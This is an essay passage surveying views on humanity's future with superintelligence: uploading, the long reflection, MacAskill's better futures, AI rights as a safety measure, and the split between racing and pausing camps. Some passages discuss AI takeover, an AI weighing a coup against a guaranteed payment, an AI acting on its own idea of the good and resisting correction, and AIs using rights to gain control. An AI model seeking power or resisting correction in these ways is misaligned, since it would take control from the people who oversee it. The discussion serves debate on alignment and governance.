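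His May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools, not replacements, contradicts this less than it seems to. He also said that the tools should "augment and elevate people", and uploading could count as an extreme form of augmentation.

Alexander doubts that merging will happen by default. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even where surgery would make it possible. A chip that lets you do sums by thinking is hardly better than a calculator in your hand, and a more useful one would require rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be yours. The human part would also soon become a burden. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects the same to be true of everything else by the time merging is possible.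 A few rich eccentrics might still merge, but they would be only slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else.

Émile Torres objects that merging would end the species anyway. Torres accepts that people have always combined with technology, from stone tools to pacemakers and cochlear implants, but argues that these help people live as human beings. Uploading would instead turn them into a new species, and perhaps into a single hive mind, so Torres would count it as terminal extinction if everyone uploaded.

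That follows if everyone merges, but Torres also predicts that the billionaires who own the computers will never let ordinary people join them. Nearly all of humanity would then stay biological, and merging alone would not end the species. The objection then depends on Torres's further belief that digital posthumans would have no use for the people they left behind. Even without that belief, it matters who owns the computers, because a company that could switch off its customers' minds would have more power over them than any employer or government has now.

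### Putting off the choice

Toby Ord and William MacAskill would rather postpone choosing among these futures. *What is existential security?* quotes the three-stage plan in Ord's book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It would then work out what is worth doing, over a long period that Ord and MacAskill call the "long reflection", and only afterwards try to achieve its potential.

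The proposed length of the long reflection ranges from centuries to a million years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill compares it to thinking before choosing a career. If humanity or its successors last a billion years, ten thousand years of reflection would be like spending about seven hours of an eighty-year life. MacAskill's main reason for such patience is that people have always been confident about moral views that later generations found appalling. Even Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, was wrong about slavery.

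In the long reflection, AIs would do moral philosophy and give people arguments, and perhaps new experiences to learn from, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. MacAskill said it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell a superintelligence to find out what is right and then do it. He allows for a gradual transfer of decisions to AIs over a very long time, so the long reflection isn't a plan for permanent human rule. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would instead have the machine predict the results of human reflection, rather than leave people to do the reflecting.

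#### Who would enforce the delay?

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that stopping people from closing off a society's options for ten thousand years would take far more power than supporters of the idea admit. In excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that small local choices often add up, within a few decades, to changes that are impractical to reverse. To prevent this for centuries, some body would have to control much more than bombs and plagues, and Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government". He also argues that people would get used to a static world of debate and come to see it as ideal. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

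Under the long reflection, humanity is supposed to make itself safe before it makes any momentous decisions. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that this may be impossible, because creating a worldwide system strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would itself be one of the most momentous decisions in history. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, adds that restricting physical progress might damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress, so that their thinking would get worse as the reflection went on.

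These objections are strongest against a reflection that stops all change. One of Hanson's critics on the forum answered that even an endless reflection would be better than destruction by AI, and that most of human history was static by modern standards. Hanson disagreed, and would prefer the unregulated world of his book *The Age of Em* to an endless reflection. In that world, copies of human minds run on computers and compete for work.

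MacAskill now prefers a looser goal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as any state of society that is on course for a near-best future. MacAskill thinks that even without knowing what that future would look like, nearly everyone has reason to want material abundance, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe and ways to avoid war. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia. But his provisional list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement, which again raises Hanson's question of who enforces it.

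MacAskill's best answer to the danger of concentrated power is a coalition of democracies. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he said that any one democracy might turn authoritarian while building superintelligence, but that five are unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so is about one in 3,000. The chances wouldn't be independent, though, because all five governments would face the temptation of the same technology at once. MacAskill admits "a huge tension" between his fear of concentrated power and a joint project that would have to stay ahead of every competitor.

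### Why survival might not be enough

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives a different reason to think beyond the choice between human survival and extinction. "Surviving" in this series means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, so a takeover by worthless AIs counts as failure even if no human dies. A world run by AIs with the right moral views could count as a great success. The argument runs as follows:

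1. The expected value of the future is the chance that we survive, multiplied by how good we can expect the future to be if we do.
2. Our chance of surviving is fairly high.
3. If we survive, we will probably get only a small fraction of the value of the best future we could feasibly reach.
4. So there is more to gain from improving the futures in which we survive than from making survival more likely.

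MacAskill illustrates this with an example in which the chance of survival is 80% and the future, given survival, is 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is 0.8 × 10%, or 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of two points, while making the surviving future perfect would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the future's quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

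The comparison depends on which is lower, humanity's chance of survival or the value of the future if it survives. Suppose that future would be worth 10% of the best possible one. For someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of survival, as a pessimist about AI might, making survival certain would add 9.5 points of expected value, while making the future perfect would add only 4.5. MacAskill acknowledges that the argument fails for people who think doom very likely. The argument also compares the sizes of the two problems, not what another year's work on either would achieve. He regards this as its weakest point, since nobody yet knows how to make the distant future better.

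The third premise needs the most defence. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a future could go wrong in many separate ways, for example in how it treats digital minds or divides the resources of space, and that one serious failure could greatly reduce the value of the whole. In their model, the value of the future is the product of its scores on several independent challenges. If there are five, and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average result is (1/2)^5, or about 3% of the maximum. A world could be mediocre by this measure and still look like paradise to us, as a rich country today might to a medieval peasant.

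*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that in this model no future is worse than nothing, although a galaxy full of suffering surely would be. This is a serious omission for the argument about survival, because surviving into such a future would be worse than dying out. MacAskill says people should take such futures seriously, but the series mostly sets them aside.

The model also seems to favour giving one person all the power, a conclusion MacAskill is reluctant to accept. If a single decision-maker handled all five challenges equally well or equally badly, the average result would be one in six, more than five times as high, even though the average score on each challenge would be the same. MacAskill calls the argument "intriguing" but points to the terrible record of centralised power. He told Wiblin that people who rise to absolute power tend to be worse than average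 and are less likely to reflect well, since nobody around them dares to disagree.

MacAskill's main lesson for AI developers is that AIs should be motivated to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be, and keep revising their view of it. This resembles Christiano's *de dicto* reading of "what H wants", but with "what is good" in place of the operator's wishes. An AI like this would give its users better advice. If it nevertheless took over, it might leave people a flourishing society of their own on Earth and use only resources outside the solar system. MacAskill doubts that companies will build it, because they want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial. An AI that acts on its own idea of the good may also be harder to correct, so he wants developers to keep working on human control.

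### Rights for AIs

People who expect humans and AIs to live side by side have to decide what legal standing the AIs will have. MacAskill sees a range of possibilities, from people owning digital minds as they own software today to digital minds owning themselves, earning wages and voting. He told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like.

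MacAskill argues for addressing the question of AI rights early because he expects almost all future beings to be digital, and because habits formed now may last. People who profit from owning AIs won't want to stop. The AIs may not complain, since companies have a reason to train them not to ask for rights, so we couldn't infer from their silence whether they were content. He mentions a right not to suffer and a right for an AI to have itself turned off. He suggests making early decisions about rights explicitly temporary, though he warns that everyone might spend heavily on gaining influence before the decisions come up for renewal.

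Giving AIs rights could also make people safer, even if AIs feel nothing. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which MacAskill cites. MacAskill's own argument is that rebellions are rare in rich democracies because most people there have a lot to lose, and an AI with an income and good treatment would also have something to lose. He would also pay AIs for useful information, for example by offering a million dollars to any AI that can demonstrate it is misaligned.

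Whether an AI would take such a deal depends on its attitude to risk. MacAskill imagines one with a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth $1 quadrillion. If it values every dollar equally, it won't give up the attempt for less than $500 trillion. But suppose each tenfold increase in wealth is worth the same to it, and a failed coup would leave it with $1,000. It would then accept a guaranteed $1 billion, because going from $1,000 to $1 billion is worth as much to it as going from $1 billion to $1 quadrillion. MacAskill therefore wants developers to make AIs risk-averse.

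Deals between AI systems and the companies that develop them would need new laws, because an AI can't sue a company that breaks its promises. An AI also can't easily tell whether an offer is real or part of a test. Developers who deceive their models in safety tests may make it harder to bargain with those models later.

Hanson's economic argument also creates a problem for this plan. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Hanson, 2023) argues that people could afford to free their AIs. Because AIs are easy to copy, competition would keep their wages close to the cost of running them, so owning them would be worth little, and humans could live well on their other property. But an AI that earns barely enough to keep running has little to lose by rebelling. The right to earn a wage would therefore not make people much safer unless the law also limited copying or gave AIs a share of the wealth.

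AIs might also use their rights to gain control. MacAskill accepts that giving them too many rights too soon would increase this risk. One of Carlsmith's readers defended coexistence by arguing that clever people don't band together against everyone else, because they have little in common besides being clever, and that AIs might be just as divided. Another reader replied that unless many of the AIs were well aligned, humans might fare about as badly even if the AIs never formed a single alliance.

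### The paperclip-lover on wages

Suppose Barnett's hired AI, which cares only about paperclips, admits this, collects its million dollars for doing so, and keeps working honestly for wages. The table shows what each position would require of an aligned AI and how well this AI would meet those requirements.

| Position | An aligned AI would ... | The paperclip-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Obey the law and respect property, and otherwise be free to change (he distrusts the word "aligned") | Passes |
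| Carlsmith | Not seek power that its users and designers didn't intend it to have | Passes, whatever its motives |
| Alexander, on successors | Be a conscious individual with wide interests, and take nothing by force | Fails as a successor, though it could be a good neighbour |
| Merging | Extend a person's mind without replacing that person's aims | Fails, because its aims would compete with the person's |
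| Long reflection | Supply arguments and leave the decisions to people | Passes while it stays out of the decisions |
| MacAskill's better futures | Try to do what is good, keep asking what that is, and accept correction | Fails, because it has no interest in the question |
| Rights for the sake of safety | Have more to gain from keeping its bargains than from breaking them | Passes while that remains true |

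MacAskill appears in the last three rows because he doesn't expect any one safeguard to be enough. He calls the kind of alignment in the bottom row "incentive-alignment". It can work on an AI whose values are wrong, but it fails, as Barnett's trade does, if the AI is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Good values would still restrain an AI that strong, but if its makers got its values wrong, nobody could make it accept a correction.

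## How the AI safety community divides over what to do

People who want different things from AI can still sign the same statement. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who now want governments to restrict such companies, also signed.

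The signers didn't have to agree on what to do about the risk, or on whose extinction they meant. Peter Singer signed, although he would accept the removal of our species if nothing else could prevent much greater misery. So did Hilary Greaves, who counts some non-biological descendants as human, and Ray Kurzweil, who has long looked forward to merging with machines. Some signers may have feared any end of *Homo sapiens*, while others may have feared only an end that left no successors.

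The signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, asked for something specific. They want a ban on developing superintelligence that lasts until:

1. scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and
2. the project has "strong public buy-in".

More than 70,000 people have signed it. In its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement, called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, five Nobel laureates and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Pro-Human AI Declaration later included the same two conditions.

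The word "controllably" partly determines what the AI is for. A machine that carried out humanity's extrapolated volition might be safe, but nobody would control it. Nobody would control Daniel Faggella's worthy successor either. The first condition would therefore keep both banned, however good they were. The second condition would let the public reject even a superintelligence that was safe and controllable.

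Tegmark writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) that he personally invited the head of every frontier AI company in the US to sign, but none of them did this time. He adds that someone at one of the top companies wanted to sign but feared for their career. Tegmark offered to collect conditional promises from people who would sign only if, say, ten colleagues did too.

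### Two camps, or more

Tegmark thinks the refusals reveal a split among people who all say they care about AI safety. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members believe that someone will build superintelligence anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so they would rather their own company or country built it. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race, because the result could be extinction, tyranny or a machine that nobody can control.

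The camps also tend to differ over rules, with Camp A preferring voluntary commitments and Camp B wanting binding standards, like those that keep a new medicine off the market until independent experts have approved it. Tegmark expects companies under such standards to still build powerful tools for science and medicine, but not to build superintelligence unless they could show that it was safe, which may be impossible.

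People can refuse to sign without belonging to Camp A. An OpenAI employee replied to Tegmark that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what counts as working on it rather than on AI in general. The employee added that a ban would probably drive development into secrecy. Tegmark answered that experts and legislators can settle the definitions once there is the political will for a ban. Settling them has become harder since President Trump gave the name "Super Intelligence" to all AI. Another reader pointed out that a ban doesn't have to be a law, since biologists observed a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1975 without one.

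A third reader would have signed the statement if it had contained only the first condition. This reader argued that popular approval is a poor test because the public has opposed many good things, including seatbelts and the smallpox vaccine. But a person who refuses to wear a seatbelt mainly endangers themselves, whereas a few companies that build superintelligence may endanger everyone, so the public has a much stronger claim to be consulted, even if it is sometimes wrong.

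Some readers objected to the labels. One agreed that the difference was real but feared that naming two sides would harden the division, and thought the post's title invited people to pick a team. Another replied, "I also don't like all of my loved ones being killed," and argued that if one group's plan will kill everyone, outsiders need to be able to tell the groups apart. The labels make clear that a person can work on AI safety and still help to build superintelligence. But they could also turn a disagreement about what will happen into a test of loyalty, which would make it harder for people to change their minds.

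One reader proposed a third group, who doubt both that anyone can align superintelligence during a race and that anyone can stop the race, and so want money and people to go to both efforts. A critic called this group "fake", arguing that practically everyone who claims to belong to it supports racing in practice. But someone else in the same discussion described holding roughly this position. They had once wanted to build superintelligence before "someone evil" did, but gave that up when they realised how hard alignment is. They now expect Camp B to fail, so they work on making Camp A less likely to kill everyone, and help Camp B whenever it has a chance. Their account shows that people can sincerely hold this position, though not that the group is large.

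A reader who leans towards Camp A complained that the camp's opponents have no political plan. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide treaty, the reader said, but leave others to work out how to get one while Russia is at war in Europe and China threatens Taiwan. The reader would have taken them more seriously if they had proposed something on the scale of New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. It is reasonable to expect a political plan from anyone who wants a ban, but Camp A needs a plan too, because racing safely depends on someone knowing how to do it in time.

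Camp B also contains people who never want superintelligence and people who only want to wait until it is safe. Several readers thought this distinction didn't matter yet, because both would advise governments to stop development now. The campaign groups Stop AI and PauseAI differ in roughly this way, and one reader said PauseAI sees the two as on the same team. Another reader was less sure, because someone who hopes for superintelligence one day might oppose measures that would make it unlikely ever to arrive.

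### From Coxon's resignation to Wang's warning

In 2026, some of the people building the most advanced AI began to ask for a slowdown. Anthropic called in June for the industry to slow or suspend development, and in late July Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

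On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to build superintelligence first because no one else would act responsibly.

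That is Camp A's argument, and Coxon called acting on it "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company’s Slack". He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, because the attack on Hugging Face had frightened people. He said preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he gave up money to issue his warning. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared it would start to cut corners as the pressure grew.

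Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right, but he stayed at the company. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one.

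Two people can agree about the danger, and even that there is no plan for dealing with it, and still disagree about whether to join the race to superintelligence. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% if a careful company gets there first and 20% if a careless one does, and that the careful company has an even chance of winning if it joins. Joining then cuts the risk from 20% to 15%. But if another strong competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds six percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 21% and the careful company should stay out.

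Nobody knows the real figures. The comparison also leaves out the option Coxon cares about most, which is getting the careful company and the careless one to stop together.

#### The company heads

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay saying the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves AI models. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models could not yet work coherently as agents or carry out serious cyberattacks. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he now considers the situation "totally different". He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially if companies used the time for alignment and security. He also fears that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over much of the internet.

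Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. However, Amodei said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as The Business Times reports in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

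Amodei's proposal would let companies keep improving their models as long as they took adequate time over safety and outside evaluators confirmed that they had. The 2025 statement would require companies to stop working towards superintelligence until scientists and the public agreed that they could go on, so a company could follow Amodei's plan in full and still break the ban.

#### The politicians

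The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly drew nearly 300 people to a Washington ballroom on 15 September. Bernie Sanders spoke and Bannon followed him directly, but they want very different things, according to NPR's guide to the factions. Sanders wants an immediate pause until scientists have set clear safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wants slower development, a national regulator and no Chinese access to American AI. He also told the audience that the US should remove all Chinese nationals from its AI laboratories, NPR reports.

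The last of these demands is hard to reconcile with Sanders's treaty. For each country to trust that the other has stopped, their experts will have to talk and probably inspect each other's work, which would be difficult if their governments had just cut off every exchange of knowledge.

Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already rejected a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the US. Later in September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit superintelligence, pause other advanced AI until there are federal safety rules, and create a department to oversee the technology. Sanders was still calling for the ban in early December.

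#### Wang on the "handover"

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who is building superintelligence as head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, attacked Camp A's main premise. Two days earlier, an Anthropic mathematician had released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the coming year's choices would do much to determine what kind of world people live in. He found it hard to imagine people controlling an AI a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. "We should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI," he wrote in the post, which TheWrap quotes at length in *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

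Wang called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only remaining question is how to make it safe. The statistician Will Fithian agreed with much of this but pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Common Dreams also reports that Fithian proposes to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China.

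In a follow-up post, Wang said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months for safety reasons, and that Mark Zuckerberg wants every AI company to use most of its computing power for serving people rather than for AI that improves itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Meta could support this by publishing how it divides its computing power between the two. Until it does, Wang has rejected Camp A's reasoning, but it is not clear that he has left the camp.

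Some critics reject the whole debate. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied to Wang that there is no risk of superintelligence arriving and that the danger is the "technofascists" who control the software.

### Do they disagree about facts or about values?

Evidence could bring the camps closer if they differ mainly in what they expect to happen, but probably not if they want different futures. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026; first released December 2025) tried to find out which is the case by analysing the Lex Fridman podcast's long interviews with scientists, technologists and others.

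They used language models to go through nearly all of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models separately worked out each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and a third model combined the results. They sorted the premises into five kinds: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, value judgements and definitions. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

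The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and found that the two contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers resolved all their other disagreements. The table compares how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments with how often it was at the root of a disagreement.

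| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the small remainder of the disagreement. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree in a typical way. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they make different predictions. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so that people can add safeguards as they go and use good AIs against bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks AIs will keep modifying themselves and humanity would get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

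In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, values were at issue more often. The entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda argued that chatbots make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the results but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner is the kind of good that people need. But that debate had far fewer conclusions, and the difference in how often values were at issue was not statistically significant.

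On succession, the results resemble the companionship debate more than the overall figures suggest. Koçak and colleagues grouped 20 optimistic and 16 pessimistic chains of reasoning under the question of whether advanced AI will be humanity's protector or its successor. Four optimistic speakers argued that machines could carry life's legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans die, because machines can repair themselves and cross space. Two pessimistic speakers also argued that machines will outlast us because they can repair themselves and we are fragile. These speakers make much the same forecast but disagree about whether it is good news. Six other pessimistic speakers feared that AI would make humans obsolete and become the successor species.

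The low overall figure for values may therefore reflect what the guests mostly discussed. People arguing about whether AI will kill everyone seldom need to explain why that would be bad. They need to say much more about values when discussing a peaceful replacement, but the study gives no separate figures for disagreements about succession. Podcast guests are also not a sample of AI researchers, and using a language model to fill in unstated premises may make people seem to agree more than they do. Koçak and colleagues reply that other researchers, who brought opposing experts together for months, also found that the dispute depended on forecasts and causes. Those experts' views still converged very little.

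#### Seventeen interviews

Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) between March 2023 and February 2024, before the two camps had names. Seven of them accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, failing institutions or people gradually losing influence.

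McLean also asked what mistakes the community had made. Some experts said it had encouraged a race by supporting the leading AI companies. Others said it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause. These are roughly the complaints Tegmark's camps now make about each other.

The interviews are a weak guide to how common any view was. McLean chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. The standard questions also covered only how AI might cause an "existential catastrophe", not what a good future would contain. Most of the experts took the term to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, with or without human extinction, so an expert who hoped for posthumans could have given the same answers as one who dreaded them.

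### Policy and goal together

The table separates what people want done about superintelligence from the future they hope for. The top row is broader than Tegmark's Camp A because it includes anyone who would keep building towards superintelligence now, even if more slowly. An "open future" is one in which humans, their descendants and AIs may all change, and nobody has decided in advance who will lead.

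| | Humans stay in charge | Open future | AI succeeds humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race, or keep building more slowly** | Suleyman, Amodei, Wang | Hanson | Sutton, Verdon |
| **Pause until conditions are met** | Tegmark | Yudkowsky and Soares | Faggella, tentatively |
| **Never build it** | Sanders | | |

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft wants superintelligence to stay subordinate to humanity forever. Amodei would slow AI development but not halt it, and he opposes handing government over to AI. Wang wants AI to give all humans more agency. Robin Hanson wants AIs to be free to change, Richard Sutton urges people to welcome their successors, and Guillaume Verdon wants to speed up the process.

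In the middle row, Tegmark wants "powerful yet controllable AI tools" and no superintelligence before it meets agreed safety standards. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop now, but still hope for a transhumanist future. Faggella is the hardest to place, because his criticism of the present race is a reason to wait but not quite a call for a ban. In the bottom row, Sanders wants a permanent ban and told NPR that AI is on a "runaway path and we’ve got to control it".

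Several prominent people don't fit this division. Coxon has suggested a temporary ban, but he didn't say in his resignation posts what he hopes will follow it. Bannon signed a call for prohibition and then gave a speech in favour of going slower. Musk endorsed Amodei's slowdown about three weeks before posting about the "biological bootloader". Émile Torres wants a permanent ban, but the reason Torres gives is the value of the species, not who should be in charge.

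Nobody appears in the last two cells of the bottom row. A permanent ban on superintelligence rules out a superintelligent successor. It leaves some room for an open future, because people could still become posthuman in other ways, such as through genetic engineering, but nobody discussed here has asked for that combination.

The people in the middle row could all support the same moratorium while each hoped for a different result. People who share a goal can also be opponents. Suleyman and Sanders both want humans to stay in charge, but Sanders's bill would require Suleyman's team to stop its work.

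### When the goal begins to matter

Suppose governments stop the development of superintelligence, and by 2040 scientists agree that they can build it safely and controllably. Sanders would still oppose building it. Tegmark's first condition would be met, so he would ask whether the public wanted it. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably want to go ahead. Faggella would ask whether the machine was conscious and could keep developing, and might reject one that was only an obedient tool.

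The public would be divided too. Transformer reports that in a US poll released with the 2025 statement, 30% of adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% said that developers should do so only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Together, 64% oppose building it now, but nearly half of them would still be opposed after scientists had agreed that it was safe. Support could then reach at most 70%, and the statement's signers have never said how much support counts as "strong public buy-in".

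If scientists instead showed that no one could ever make superintelligence safe, those who say "never" and those who say "not until it is safe" would both want it never to be built.

Tegmark's readers were right that the two groups can give the same advice about the next training run. But their aims could clash long before 2040, once someone has to write the rules. Sanders and Casar have already put a permanent ban and a temporary pause into one bill, so their allies have to decide which systems each should cover. A treaty with China would be much harder to change than an American law, which a later Congress could repeal fairly easily, so anyone who hopes for superintelligence one day would want the treaty to include a date or a procedure for ending the ban.

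The allies would also disagree about research during the pause. Someone who wants to end the ban safely has good reason to fund alignment research, but a supporter of a permanent ban might see it as preparation for breaking the ban. Faggella would want studies of machine consciousness. Yudkowsky would want research on making humans more intelligent, which other supporters of the pause might find as alarming as AI.

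The difference in goals already matters for the people in the top row. A company that keeps building has to choose how to train its models to behave, and a model meant to accept human authority forever needs different training from one meant to govern itself some day. The same model can't satisfy both Suleyman and Sutton, and without a pause, developers will choose between the two goals while the dispute continues.
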